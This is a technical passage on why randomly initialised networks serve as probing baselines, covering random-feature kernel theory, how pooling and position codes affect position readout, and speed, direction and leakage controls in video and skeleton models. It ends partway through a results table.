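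In the limit of many units, a ReLU halves the squared distance between frames that are nearly alike. For frames at right angles, it reduces the squared distance to 34 percent of its original value. If all frames have the same length, each frame keeps its nearest neighbours in the same order. With finitely many units, the squared length of a frame's features has a relative standard deviation of √(5/m), which is 14 percent for 256 units and 8 percent for 768.

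Stacking layers compresses the differences further. Two frames at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0.32 after one wide random ReLU layer, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. By then, most of the activation is common to all frames. According to Novak and colleagues, with enough depth the similarities approach a fixed value and the activations no longer carry information that separates one input from another. Well before that, the informative part of the activations becomes small, and a ridge probe with a fixed penalty has trouble using it. This may be one reason probe accuracy on the random AlexNet fell after the second layer.

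### The random-features theorem and its limits

The argument so far concerns infinitely many units. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, proved a guarantee for a finite number. Kernel methods are slow on large datasets because they need a table of similarities between all pairs of training examples. To speed them up, Rahimi and Recht replaced the kernel with a short list of random features, which let them use fast linear regression.

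Their theorem applies to continuous positive definite kernels that depend only on the difference x − y, scaled so that k(x, x) = 1. The inputs must lie in a closed and bounded set M in d dimensions. To build the features, the method draws D random frequencies ω from the kernel's Fourier transform and computes cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) for each, divided by √D. If z(x) denotes these features, then

Pr[ sup |z(x)·z(y) − k(x, y)| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2⁸ · (σ_p diam(M)/ε)² · exp(−Dε²/(4(d + 2))),

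where the supremum covers all pairs in M, diam(M) is the largest distance between two inputs, and σ_p² is the mean squared length of ω. A kernel whose similarity falls off quickly has a large σ_p.

For image-sized inputs the bound is very loose. A CIFAR-10 picture has d = 3,072 values, so even if σ_p diam(M) were only 1, the right-hand side would stay above 1 for ε = 0.1 until D passed 12 million. According to *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Sutherland and Schneider's *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (2015) lowered the constant from 256 to 66, but that only reduces the threshold to about 11 million. The bound is this loose because it covers every possible pair of inputs, including patterns of static that no camera would record. For one fixed pair, Rahimi and Recht give the much smaller bound 2 exp(−Dε²/2). With 768 frequencies,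 the chance of an error above 0.1 is at most about 4 percent.

ReLU layers fall outside the theorem, since their features are not sinusoids and their kernel depends on lengths and angles. Kutluozen and colleagues prove a more general result that is closer to what a probe needs. Suppose k variables each have norm at most R in the function space of the kernel, and no random feature exceeds K in size. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, some linear readout of d random features has a total mean squared error of at most ε, provided that

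d ≥ kK²R²/(εδ).

The norm R measures how large the readout weights would have to be with infinitely many features. Doubling R quadruples the number of features the guarantee requires. ReLU features with normally distributed weights have no upper limit K, but giving every weight vector the same length and a random direction creates one and can leave the kernel unchanged.

This result guarantees that good readout weights exist, but not that they can be found with a limited number of labels. *Towards A Unified Analysis of Random Fourier Features* (2018) notes that approximating the kernel is only a means to an end, and that a separate line of research studies the prediction error directly. Rudi and Rosasco (2016) showed in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* that, for ridge regression on n examples, a number of random features proportional to √n log n is enough for an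 error bound that shrinks as 1/√n. Earlier results had suggested that a number proportional to n was necessary. For n = 5,000, √n log n is about 600, although the constant of proportionality may be large.

Kutluozen and colleagues fitted their DINOv3 probes on 5,000 pictures with 768 features, so their untrained baseline is a useful check on whether networks of ordinary width reach the limit. Untrained DINOv3 predicted the positions of people and animals from the CLS token with a mean R² of 0.33, or 0.66 when they chose the penalty by cross-validation. Trained DINOv3 did clearly better in both cases. But in their simulation with only two underlying variables, about 100 random features were enough for an almost perfect readout.

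In Rahimi and Recht's experiments, performance also depended on the task. On a census classification task with 32,000 examples, ridge regression on 500 random frequencies had a test error of 14.9 percent, compared with 15.1 percent for an exact kernel method. On a forest-cover dataset with 522,000 examples, ridge regression on 5,000 frequencies had an error of 11.6 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for the exact method. Rahimi and Recht's explanation is that smooth random features do well when the answer can be interpolated between examples, but badly when the method has to memorise many local exceptions. They matched the exact method on the forest data with random features that instead sort inputs into the cells of random grids.

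### A bright spot on a line of eight pixels

The kernel of a single fully connected layer does not depend on how the pixels are arranged, because shuffling them in the same way in every frame would leave all lengths and angles unchanged. A convolutional network does use their arrangement, and a very small example shows how this affects position.

In a row of eight pixels, numbered 1 to 8, pixel p is 1 and the rest are 0. A random filter weights each pixel's left neighbour by 0.5, the pixel itself by −0.3 and its right neighbour by 0.8, then a ReLU is applied to the sum. The output is 0.5 at position p + 1, whose left neighbour is p, and 0.8 at position p − 1, whose right neighbour is p. At p itself, the ReLU turns −0.3 into 0.

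As long as the spot is not at either end, the probe

p̂ = (sum of each output times its position + 0.3) / 1.3

recovers its position exactly. For p = 4, the outputs are 0.8 at position 3 and 0.5 at position 5, so the sum is 4.9 and p̂ is 5.2/1.3 = 4. The ends need a rule for what lies beyond the line. Circular padding joins the two ends, so that pixel 8 becomes the left neighbour of pixel 1. The eight output patterns are then shifted copies of one another, and no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Some set of eight probe weights therefore gives the right answer for every p. A filter whose three weights all happen to be negative would produce no output, but a layer with many filters will contain others that do.

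Global averaging removes the position completely. With circular padding, the average output is (0.5 + 0.8)/8 = 0.1625 wherever the spot is. Another filter would give a different average, but that average would be the same for all eight positions, so adding channels cannot recover the position.

Zero padding, which treats everything beyond the line as 0, restores some information about position. For a spot at pixel 1, the output of 0.8 would fall at position 0, which does not exist, so the average drops to 0.0625. For a spot at pixel 8, the output of 0.5 is lost and the average is 0.1. The six positions in between still give 0.1625. With several filters, a linear probe can identify both ends exactly and predict the middle, 4.5, for the other six positions. If all positions are equally common, its R² is 0.58, even though it cannot distinguish those six. On a line of 224 pixels, the same border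 effect would give an R² of only 0.03.

Each further layer carries the border's influence one pixel inwards. Four layers are enough to reach every position on the eight-pixel line, but a wide image needs many more. If the filter skips positions, producing outputs only at even ones as a convolution with a stride of 2 does, the average distinguishes odd from even values of p but not left from right.

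### The kernels of wide convolutional networks

Novak and colleagues worked out the general case. They showed that the output of a random convolutional network, over all draws of the weights, approaches a Gaussian process as the number of channels grows. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution, with a kernel supplying the covariances. The calculation tracks a similarity K(a, b) between location a in one image and location b in the other. Each layer updates it in two steps:

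- It averages K(a + s, b + s) over all offsets s that the filter covers.
- It applies the formula for the nonlinear function, which for a ReLU is the angle formula above.

A probe on the unpooled output then has the kernel

k(x, x′) = average of K(a, a) over all locations a,

up to constants, and a probe on the globally averaged output has

k(x, x′) = average of K(a, b) over all pairs of locations a and b.

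The unpooled kernel compares each region of one image with the same region of the other, while the pooled kernel compares it with every region of the other. Moving an object therefore changes the pooled kernel's value only at the borders.

Without pooling, a very wide random convolutional network has the same kernel whether its filters are shared across the image or drawn independently at each location. Sharing filters therefore makes no difference to a linear probe on such a network. The probe does benefit from each unit taking input from only a small neighbourhood.

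Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved an equivalence that explains why pooling destroys position information. With circular padding, kernel regression on globally averaged features makes the same predictions as regression on unpooled features after adding every shifted copy of every training image with its original label. This makes sense for a label like "cat", which doesn't depend on position. But if the label is the ball's position, the enlarged training set contains the ball at every location with the label "30" and again at every location with the label "31", so no method could learn position from it.

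These kernels also show how accurate an untrained network could be if its width were unlimited. Novak and colleagues reported test errors on CIFAR-10, which convert to the following accuracies.

| Architecture | Infinitely wide random network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.9% | 55.3% |
| Convolutional, unpooled | 67.1% | 82.4% |
| Convolutional, globally averaged | 77.4% | 85.2% |

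In the random networks, local filters add 8 points and pooling adds another 10. The fully connected random network even beats its trained counterpart. Training helps the unpooled convolutional network most, adding 15 points. Novak and colleagues suspect that trained networks of finite width benefit from shared filters in this case, while the infinitely wide random network cannot. They had only enough computing power to evaluate one pooled kernel, so its 77.4 percent may not be the best possible.

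Li and colleagues raised the figure to 81 percent by averaging over small neighbourhoods instead of the whole image, which corresponds to shifting the training images by only a few pixels. They reached 89 percent, the accuracy of a trained AlexNet, by also adding mirrored images and using patches cut from the training images as the first layer's filters. The 89 percent result is not an untrained baseline in the usual sense, because the filters come from the data. Arora and colleagues (2019) reached just under 78 percent with a related kernel in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, but that kernel describes infinitely wide networks after all their layers have been trained, so the result does not belong in this comparison either.

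Real untrained networks usually score lower, as the random AlexNet did on the same pictures. The exception is the random TimeCycle encoder, whose score matches that of the best kernel that uses no image patches. Its different architecture or leftover pretrained weights could explain this.

### Averaging the tokens of a transformer

The kernel argument also covers transformers. *Tensor Programs I* (2019) extends the link between wide random networks and Gaussian processes to any standard architecture, and Novak and colleagues note that later work included self-attention, which mixes a transformer's tokens. Whether a probe can find an object's position in the averaged tokens depends on how the network represents location.

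Many vision transformers turn patch p_i into a token by multiplying it by a matrix E and adding a position code c_i, a fixed list of numbers for location i. The average of the tokens is

average of (E p_i + c_i) = E · (average patch) + (average code).

The first term depends on what things the picture contains but not on where those things are, and the second is the same for every picture. Each token carried both content and location, but averaging the tokens discards which content was at which location.

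A nonlinear step before the averaging restores the position information. Suppose a picture has four patches, one bright and three dark, and a random unit receives 1 from the bright patch and 0 from each dark one. The position codes add −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 to the unit's values at the four locations. Without a ReLU, these values average 0.25 wherever the bright patch is, but applying a ReLU before averaging makes the average depend on the patch's location.

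| Location of the bright patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average without ReLU | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average with ReLU | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At location 1, the position code is so negative that the unit stays at zero even with the bright patch, so the patch adds nothing. At locations 3 and 4, the patch adds its full value. The position code shifts each token relative to the bend of the ReLU, so the same content can contribute different amounts at different locations. This unit cannot separate locations 3 and 4, but other random units will have their bends elsewhere, and a linear probe can combine them.

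The effect depends on how large the position codes are relative to the content. Learned position codes that start close to zero hardly move the tokens along the bend, so the averages contain only a faint trace of location. Fixed codes with values between −1 and 1 leave a stronger trace.

Two features of untrained transformers keep this trace small. Each block adds its update to the token instead of replacing the token (the residual stream), and the small random weights make these updates small. Even the last layer's tokens are therefore close to the original E p_i + c_i, so a probe on all the unpooled tokens can read the pixels linearly at every depth. A probe on averaged tokens has to rely on the updates, where the nonlinear steps have combined content with location. This signal is faint, so the probe needs large weights to read it, and the result will depend heavily on the ridge penalty.

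The other is near-uniform attention, which adds nearly the same vector to every token. An attention step converts scores between tokens into positive attention weights that sum to 1, and the network's small random weights keep those scores close to zero. With 196 tokens and scores between −0.1 and 0.1, every attention weight lies between about 0.004 and 0.006. The small ReLU-like networks that process each token separately after the attention step must then do most of the binding of content to location.

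By this argument, averaging should remove almost all information about position in untrained DINOv3, which adds no position code to its tokens. But Kutluozen and colleagues predicted positions from its averaged tokens and found a mean correlation of 0.51 with the true positions, compared with 0.91 after training. Their scenes may partly explain this. When an object moves, it covers a different part of the background, may overlap another object, and crosses the patch borders at different points. These changes alter the contents of the patches, and therefore their average, even without a position code. Probing the average of the raw patches would test this explanation.

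### Neighbours shared between random seeds

If wide random networks approximate a fixed kernel, two networks with the same architecture but different random weights should represent the same images as similar. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, measured this for several families of vision models. For each image in a test set, they found the 10 nearest other images in each network and computed the fraction that appeared in both lists. In a set of 1,000 images, unrelated networks would share about 1 percent by chance.

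| Networks compared | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|
| Same architecture, two random seeds | 0.72 to 0.89 (mean 0.83) |
| Different architecture families, both random | about 0.54 on average |
| Pretrained and random | 0.09 to 0.28 (mean 0.19) |

The first row matches the kernel argument's prediction. The second suggests that a good part of the agreement comes from the images themselves, since very different random networks still share about half of their neighbours. Comparing the random networks' neighbours with those in raw pixels would show how large that part is. The drop to 0.19 means training replaces most of the initial neighbours.

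The architecture seems to retain some influence after training. Across 21 pairs of vision families, overlap between the random networks correlated with overlap between the pretrained ones (r = 0.69). For language models, Gröger and colleagues found lower agreement between seeds, from 0.4 to 0.8, which they attribute to the greater variety of designs.

Features that vary little have hardly any effect on neighbour lists, as with the similarity matrices of Mahner and colleagues. Two seeds could therefore share most neighbours and still differ in how well a probe can decode a small object. These differences should shrink as networks get wider. Novak and colleagues estimated kernels by averaging over M random networks with n channels each, and the variance of the estimate was proportional to 1/(Mn). A few seeds should be enough for a stable baseline in a network with thousands of channels, but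 a narrow network may need many.

### Cheap and expensive variables

The position of a large object is much easier to read out from random features than that of a small one. For a white object that covers A pixels of a black frame, the horizontal position is a weighted sum of the pixels, where each weight is the pixel's column number divided by A. The squared norm of this readout is therefore proportional to 1/A². It is 625 times larger for a ball of 4 pixels than for a figure of 100 pixels, so the guarantee of Kutluozen and colleagues requires 625 times as many random features for the same accuracy. That number is sufficient, but the number actually needed may rise less steeply. Measurements show a difference in the same direction. Untrained DINOv3 predicted the positions of the larger people with an R² of 0.41 and those of the small animals with an R² of 0.17, and tuning the penalty did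 not remove the difference.

Displays in a fixed place, such as the score in an Atari game, are easy to read out because the probe needs weights on only a few pixels, each of which changes a lot from one digit to the next. Overall brightness and dominant colour are even easier because they are averages of the pixels, which pooling also preserves.

Relations between distant parts of an image are hard to read out from a random network. To decide whether two objects have the same colour, a probe needs products of pixels from both. A screen of 84 by 84 pixels has about 25 million products of two pixels, and a fully connected random layer spreads the small quadratic part of its kernel over all of them. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels has only 45 such products. Local contrast, edges and simple textures are therefore much easier to read out from a convolutional network, but a probe can't compare distant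 parts of the screen until many layers have widened the units' receptive fields.

The category of an object in a photograph combines both difficulties, since it depends on many pixels jointly and must not change with position, size or lighting. Pooling over a random convolutional network handles changes in position, which helps explain accuracies near 80 percent on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Pooling helps much less with size and lighting, which may be part of why the random AlexNet did so poorly on ImageNet.

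Pooling has the opposite effect on object position, which is among the easiest variables to read out from an unpooled map and among the hardest from a global average. Speed and direction require a comparison between frames, which an untrained network can provide only if its layers combine several frames before the probe reads their output.

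## Position, speed and direction in untrained models of video and body movement

A probe needs information from at least two frames to read velocity, speed or direction from an untrained network. The form of the input determines how much the network has to contribute. Velocity is a weighted sum of joint coordinates from different frames, while with pixel input the network has to compare the frames with a nonlinear operation before a probe on pooled features can detect any motion.

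### Velocity and speed from joint coordinates

Motion-capture systems and depth cameras describe a moving body as a skeleton, which lists the coordinates of its joints in every frame. If a wrist is at p₁ in one frame and at p₂ in the next, Δt seconds later, its velocity is

v = (p₂ − p₁)/Δt.

If a wrist's horizontal coordinate changes from 0.40 to 0.43 m between consecutive frames at 30 frames per second, its horizontal velocity is 0.9 m/s. A linear probe computes this exactly by giving the two coordinates weights of −30 and +30. Acceleration, (p₃ − 2p₂ + p₁)/Δt², is a weighted sum of three coordinates.

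A random linear layer leaves velocity just as easy to read with a linear probe. Let x list the coordinates of all joints in two frames, let a be the weights that give the velocity a·x, and let Mx be the layer's output. If M is invertible, a probe with weights b = (Mᵀ)⁻¹a gives the same velocity, because b·(Mx) = a·x. A skeleton with 25 joints in 3D has 150 coordinates over two frames, so a random layer with 150 or more units almost surely allows an exact readout.

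Averaging over frames can destroy information about velocity. A wrist that moves steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 m has the same average position as one that moves back along the same path. A probe can still recover the average velocity if random filters combine neighbouring frames before the averaging. A filter's output at time t is a·p_t + b·p_(t+1), so its average over the clip is a weighted sum of two mean positions, one over all frames except the last and one over all frames except the first. Two filters with different weights let a probe recover both means, and their difference is the average step per frame. In a clip of 50 frames in which the wrist moves 0.4 m, that difference is only 8 mm, so a ridge penalty can easily suppress it.

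Measurement noise further obscures the signal. If each coordinate has an independent error of 1 cm, the velocity computed from two frames has an error of 0.42 m/s, and the acceleration computed from three has an error of 22 m/s², more than twice the acceleration of a falling object.

Speed is the length of the velocity vector, √(v_x² + v_y² + v_z²), and no weighted sum of coordinates equals it. If a dataset contains every movement together with its reverse, and speed does not depend on where the joint is, the best linear prediction of speed is its mean, with an R² of 0. A layer of ReLU units can help, because max(0, u) + max(0, −u) is the absolute value of u. For movement in a plane, the sum of the absolute velocities along four axes 45 degrees apart is proportional to speed to within 4 percent, and eight well-chosen ReLU units can compute this sum. Random units are less efficient. They also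 receive the positions, which vary far more than the steps between frames. The position therefore usually determines whether u is positive, and the unit responds to the step linearly or not at all.

Direction is easier than speed for a linear probe to recover. Researchers usually fit the probe to the cosine and sine of the angle, and the cosine is v_x divided by speed. If all movements had the same speed, the cosine would be a weighted sum of coordinates. If the whole-number speeds from 1 to 7 are equally common in all directions, the best weighted sum of the velocity components predicts the cosine with an R² of (mean speed)²/(mean squared speed), which is 16/20, or 0.80. So a linear probe on raw joint coordinates can recover velocity perfectly, direction fairly well and speed hardly at all.

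### How a random filter responds to a moving image

The following argument for video is a derivation under simplified assumptions, and no experiment is behind it. Take a row of pixels whose two ends are joined. A random filter covers two frames, with weights w₁ for the first frame and w₂ for the second, so its response at location x is

r(x) = Σ w₁(u) f₁(x + u) + Σ w₂(v) f₂(x + v),

where f₁ and f₂ are the brightness values of the frames. Suppose the whole picture moves by d pixels between them, so that f₂(x) = f₁(x − d). The average of r(x) over all locations is the mean brightness times the sum of the filter's weights, whatever d is. Pooling a purely linear response therefore removes the motion.

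Squaring the response before pooling keeps it. Let R(k) be the image's autocorrelation, the average of f₁(x) f₁(x + k) over all locations, which measures how well the picture matches a copy of itself shifted by k pixels. Multiplying out the square gives

average of r² = A + B + 2 Σ w₁(u) w₂(v) R(u − v + d),

where the sum covers all pairs of u and v. A comes from the first frame alone and B from the second, and neither depends on d. The displacement appears only in the cross term. Collecting the pairs with the same offset k = v − u into W(k) = Σ w₁(u) w₂(u + k) turns the cross term into 2 Σ W(k) R(d − k).

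For example, let w₁ be (0.5, −0.3, 0.8) and w₂ be (0.6, 0.4, −0.7). Let the picture be a fine random texture that matches itself only when unshifted, so R(0) = 1 and all other values of R are 0. The average squared response is then 1.99 + 2W(d).

| Displacement d | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared response | 1.99 | 2.95 | 2.27 | 1.23 | 2.81 | 1.29 | 1.99 |

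The responses to displacements of 1 and −1 differ, so pooling preserves the sign of the displacement as well as its size. The response of a single filter pair varies irregularly with the displacement d, but a linear probe on five or more random pairs can in general recover any function of d between −2 and 2. The filters are too narrow to distinguish larger displacements in either direction, which all give a response of 1.99.

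The sign is lost if W(k) equals W(−k) for all k, as happens when both frames have the same filter. Independent random filters almost never meet this condition, but copying an image network's filters to every frame of a video network creates it in the first layer.

A real network is more complicated than this calculation. A ReLU computes max(0, r) instead of squaring r, but max(0, r) equals half of r plus half of |r|, and |r| also depends on the match between frames. Smooth pictures have a broad autocorrelation, so neighbouring displacements give similar responses. Doubling a picture's contrast quadruples R and every squared response, so a probe can confuse contrast with motion unless all the videos look alike. A transformer averages over a grid of patches instead of every pixel, so its response also varies with how a small object lines up with the grid.

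None of these complications makes direction harder to read than speed. An untrained encoder that combines neighbouring frames should provide some information about both.

### Speed and direction in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2

Joseph and colleagues found a clear difference between the two in trained encoders. They probed VideoMAE-v2 and V-JEPA 2, a family of video encoders trained to predict their own representations of hidden parts of a video. Their main motion dataset has 392 clips, one for each combination of 8 directions, 7 speeds and 7 starting positions. In each, a single ball, filmed from above, rolls in a straight line at constant speed for 16 frames. A second set of 280 clips shows the ball accelerating from rest. They trained linear probes on the average of all tokens and used five-fold cross-validation.

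Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through the model. They began to distinguish possible from impossible events at about the same depth as direction.

V-JEPA 2 puts two successive frames into each token, as in the derivation above. The ball is 60 cm wide and moves between 4 and 29 cm per frame, so its images in the two frames always overlap, but overlap less at higher speeds. The ball and floor also look the same from clip to clip, so changes in contrast cannot be mistaken for changes in motion. Random filters followed by a nonlinear step could therefore make speed readable in the first layers. Joseph and colleagues report no probe scores for an untrained encoder, so their results do not show whether the early speed signal comes from training.

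Probing an untrained V-JEPA 2 would test whether these signals depend on training. If speed were as readable in its first layers as in those of the trained model, the early signal would come from the architecture and the simple scenes. If the direction score also rose a third of the way through the untrained network, learned weights would not be needed to explain the transition. A flat direction score across the untrained layers would support the claim that training builds the direction signal.

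Existing evidence suggests that the direction signal in V-JEPA 2 comes from training. In the trained model's early layers, direction signals are tied to particular places in the frame. A probe on averaged tokens can combine them and score modestly, but a probe on a single patch fails, and a probe fitted on one half of the frame does not work on the other half. In the 24-layer version, both kinds of probe improve sharply around layer 8. When Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby patches and moments around this layer, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while ImageNet accuracy hardly changed (33.7 to 33.1 percent). An untrained transformer spreads its attention almost evenly, so it is unlikely to have the local attention that the direction signal depends on.

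The R² of 0.97 is also higher than the 0.80 that a weighted sum of the ball's exact velocity could reach with these seven speeds. The trained network must therefore have gone beyond preserving velocity and largely separated direction from speed.

### An untrained video generator

Jain and Wu (2026) did include a random network in *RigidBench*, where they probed Wan 2.2, a transformer that generates video by removing noise step by step. They simulated falling, bouncing and colliding objects, so they knew each object's exact state in every frame. They added noise to these videos at five levels, passed them through the transformer and recorded the activations after every block. For each object and moment, they averaged only the tokens that the simulator's masks assigned to that object. They fitted linear and small neural-network probes to the original model, a version trained further on the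 simulated videos, and a randomly initialised copy, using separate videos to train and test the probes.

Probes of the random copy scored above chance on an object's position and on whether the object was touching something. Jain and Wu attribute this to the spatial structure already present in the input and the arrangement of the tokens. Linear probes showed the benefit of training most clearly, because neural-network probes recovered enough of this structure from the random copy to narrow the gap between it and the trained model.

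This baseline had two advantages over an ordinary untrained network. The random transformer received video compressed by Wan's trained compressor, so the baseline still included some learned processing. The masks also identified which tokens belonged to which object, so the network did not have to find the object in the scene. The gap between the original model and the random copy therefore measures only what training added to the transformer when the object is easy to locate.

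Probes recovered velocity, orientation and rotation poorly even from the trained model. The task differed from the one used with V-JEPA 2, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Joseph and colleagues averaged over a whole clip in which one ball kept the same velocity, whereas Jain and Wu tried to read the velocity of one object at one moment, when it might be falling or colliding. The models also have different training objectives, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

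### Possible and impossible events

Random weights do much worse when the task is to recognise a physically impossible event. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, on pairs of videos in which one shows an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. V-JEPA has an encoder, which represents what has happened so far, and a predictor, which estimates the representation of the next frames. The model's "surprise" is the distance between that estimate and the actual representation. The video with the greater surprise counts as the model's choice of the impossible one, and guessing would be right half the time.

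They compared 5 trained networks with 20 untrained ones on three benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy for the properties where training made a statistically significant difference.

| Benchmark and property | Untrained (%) | Trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys, object permanence | 51.4 | 85.7 |
| IntPhys, continuity | 51.2 | 86.3 |
| IntPhys, shape constancy | 51.7 | 83.7 |
| GRASP, object permanence | 54.1 | 70.7 |
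| GRASP, continuity | 55.0 | 65.0 |
| GRASP, support | 58.4 | 98.1 |
| GRASP, gravity | 55.3 | 74.9 |
| GRASP, inertia | 54.3 | 62.0 |
| InfLevel, object permanence | 52.5 | 72.1 |

Training made no significant difference to colour constancy, solidity or collisions on GRASP, or to gravity or solidity on InfLevel. Without the untrained networks for comparison, readers might have taken a score of 58 percent on support as evidence of weak physical understanding. Garrido and colleagues included the untrained networks because some benchmarks contain low-level biases. Their procedure may also have raised the scores a little, because they chose the number of past frames that worked best for each model and property, and the best of several scores obtained by guessing tends to be above 50 percent. The 20 untrained networks had a standard deviation of 10.5 points on support, so a single one could easily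 have scored 69 percent.

Untrained networks do so poorly on the surprise test partly because it doesn't use a fitted probe. A probe that reads speed from random features learns from labelled examples which features to combine. The surprise test instead uses the network's own predictor, and an untrained predictor's estimates have no useful relation to the next frames.

The label is also more complex. Suppose an object can be present or absent before a screen rises and after it falls, with all four combinations equally common. The event is possible when the two values match, so if presence is +1 and absence is −1, the label is their product. Neither value alone, nor any weighted sum of the two, predicts it better than chance. Speed also depends on products of pixels, but those pixels lie close together in neighbouring frames, where one random filter can cover both. Here the two relevant moments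 may be many frames apart, and the network must combine them while ignoring everything in between.

How well VideoMAE-v2 does depends on the test. When Garrido and colleagues measured its surprise, or prediction error, it scored only marginally above untrained networks. But when Joseph and colleagues fitted probes to its largest version on IntPhys, accuracy rose with depth much as it did in V-JEPA 2. Information can be present in a network's layers without affecting its prediction errors, so the near-chance surprise scores of untrained V-JEPA don't show how well a probe fitted to its features would do. Such a probe might also score near chance, since linear probes on the early layers of the trained V-JEPA 2 did so on IntPhys.

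### Leakage between neighbouring frames

A probe can appear to read velocity from features that cannot contain it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues studied encoders that process one frame at a time (*FROZEN IN A FRAME*, 2026). Simulators usually draw each frame from object positions alone, without motion blur, so two scenes with the same positions but opposite velocities have identical pixels. Any single-frame encoder, trained or random, gives them identical outputs. A probe can predict velocity from these outputs only as far as position predicts it, for example if objects near the left wall usually move right.

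In an early version of their evaluation, Zhang and colleagues obtained an R² of about 0.86 for velocity. They had divided individual frames at random between training and test data, which let the probe copy velocities from neighbouring frames. With 20 percent of frames in the test set, about 96 percent of test frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. When they instead kept each episode entirely in the training set or the test set, the R² for velocity from a single frame fell to between −0.003 and 0 on four benchmarks, while the R² for position was between 0.94 and 0.98.

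This makes the single-frame velocity probe a useful negative control for any motion study. A researcher can fit it with the same split as the main experiment and compare it with a probe that receives only the true positions. A single-frame score well above the position-only score suggests leakage. Zhang and colleagues also ran the position-only probe, and its R² never exceeded 0.08.

An untrained network can benefit from leakage as much as a trained one, because random weights also give neighbouring frames similar activations. A small gap between the trained and untrained networks may then mean only that both probes are copying labels from neighbouring frames. Shuffling the labels frame by frame would not reveal this, because it also removes the similarity between neighbouring labels. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) uses a version of this control for paired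 videos.

Giving the probe two or three successive frames did not help Zhang and colleagues either, although velocity is the difference between two positions. Small position errors may explain this. Suppose a ball's position has a standard deviation of 50 pixels and a probe predicts it with an R² of 0.95. The probe's typical error is then 11 pixels. If the errors in two frames are independent, the difference between the two estimates has a typical error of 16 pixels. If velocity has a standard deviation of 3 pixels per frame, this difference can predict it with an R² of at most 0.03. The environments may also contribute, since Zhang and colleagues found that PushT, one of the benchmarks, damps motion so strongly that objects keep little of their velocity from one step to the next.

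### Position as a shortcut to direction

Even a correct split doesn't help if the labels can be inferred from position. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) took 1,200 short clips of people handling objects and made a reversed, a half-speed and a mirrored copy of each. They fitted linear probes to frozen encoders to tell the two versions apart in each case, so chance accuracy was 50%. For the mirrored clips, the label was whether the motion went left to right or right to left.

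| Accuracy (%) | SigLIP | ViCLIP | VideoMAE | V-JEPA 2.1, large | V-JEPA 2.1, giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 97.4 | 97.5 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Normal or half speed | 73.5 | 70.3 | 76.8 | 81.2 | 84.7 |
| Forward or backward | 65.3 | 56.9 | 65.1 | 80.8 | 79.7 |

SigLIP, an image encoder that processes each frame separately, nearly matches the video encoders at distinguishing leftward from rightward motion. Kim and colleagues explain that the object's position at the first time step is enough to solve this task. An object that is about to move right usually starts on the left. Random features often preserve position, so an untrained network might also score well without representing motion.

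A still-image control can expose the shortcut, but the result depends on which frame is repeated. Kim and colleagues tested their finished video-language models on clips that repeated the middle frame, and one model's average score on six sets of motion questions fell from 95.0 to 37.9 percent, close to the chance level of 33.3. The drop shows that the model's answers did not come from the middle frame alone, but the model could still have used the starting position, which this control also removes. Repeating the first frame is a stricter test for a direction task because it keeps the starting position.

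The same check would help interpret *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026), in which a linear probe on the frozen vision encoder of a video-language model distinguished four directions of motion with 99.8 percent accuracy. The experiment was meant to test whether information about direction reaches the encoder's output, and the score shows that it does. The score alone can't show that the encoder learned to represent motion.

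Randomising the starting position makes it harder to predict direction from position, but may not prevent it. Joseph and colleagues drew each ball's starting position from the same square, 4 m on a side, for every direction and speed, so the first frame carries no information about direction. But over the whole clip, balls that roll right are on average further to the right. If we ignore balls that leave the picture, then with their speeds and clip length, a ball's average position alone predicts the cosine of its direction with an R² of 0.34, and its final position does so with an R² of 0.60. A modest direction score from averaged tokens in an early layer could therefore come partly from position. Choosing starting points so that every path has its midpoint in the same region would stop the average position from predicting direction, but the starting position would then predict it. A safer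 approach is to compare the probe with one that receives the true position at a single moment.

Relative speed can also be judged from a simple cue, the change in brightness between frames. Kim and colleagues made questions about relative speed by stacking two playbacks of the same clip, with one running faster. In an audit of 300 such clips, the average change in brightness between successive frames was always larger in the faster half. On a separate set of clips with three possible answers, a linear probe was right 86.7 percent of the time using frozen V-JEPA and 36.4 percent using SigLIP, where guessing would give 33.3 percent. SigLIP's near-chance score shows that a linear probe needs more than separate descriptions of each frame. But the amount of change between frames is a fixed nonlinear calculation that requires no learning, and even an untrained V-JEPA combines frames in its first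 step. Testing an untrained V-JEPA would show how much of the difference between the two encoders comes from the way V-JEPA takes in video.

### Recognising actions from skeletons

Models of body movement start from joint coordinates, which leave out the background, the lighting and the person's appearance. Su, Liu and Shlizerman (2019), in *PREDICT & CLUSTER*, measured how well an untrained network could recognise actions from such data. Their encoder is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one frame at a time and updates a list of numbers called its hidden state. It has three layers of 1,024 units that process the sequence forwards and three that process it backwards. The final states from the two directions together give 2,048 numbers.

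To classify a new sequence, Su and colleagues found the training sequence with the most similar features and copied its label. This nearest-neighbour method has no weights to fit, so it can't compute the action from the features as a flexible probe might. The trained versions of the encoder learned to reproduce their input sequences without action labels. The team also reimplemented LongT GAN, an earlier method of the same kind.

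| Accuracy (%) | Guessing | Untrained encoder | LongT GAN | Best trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
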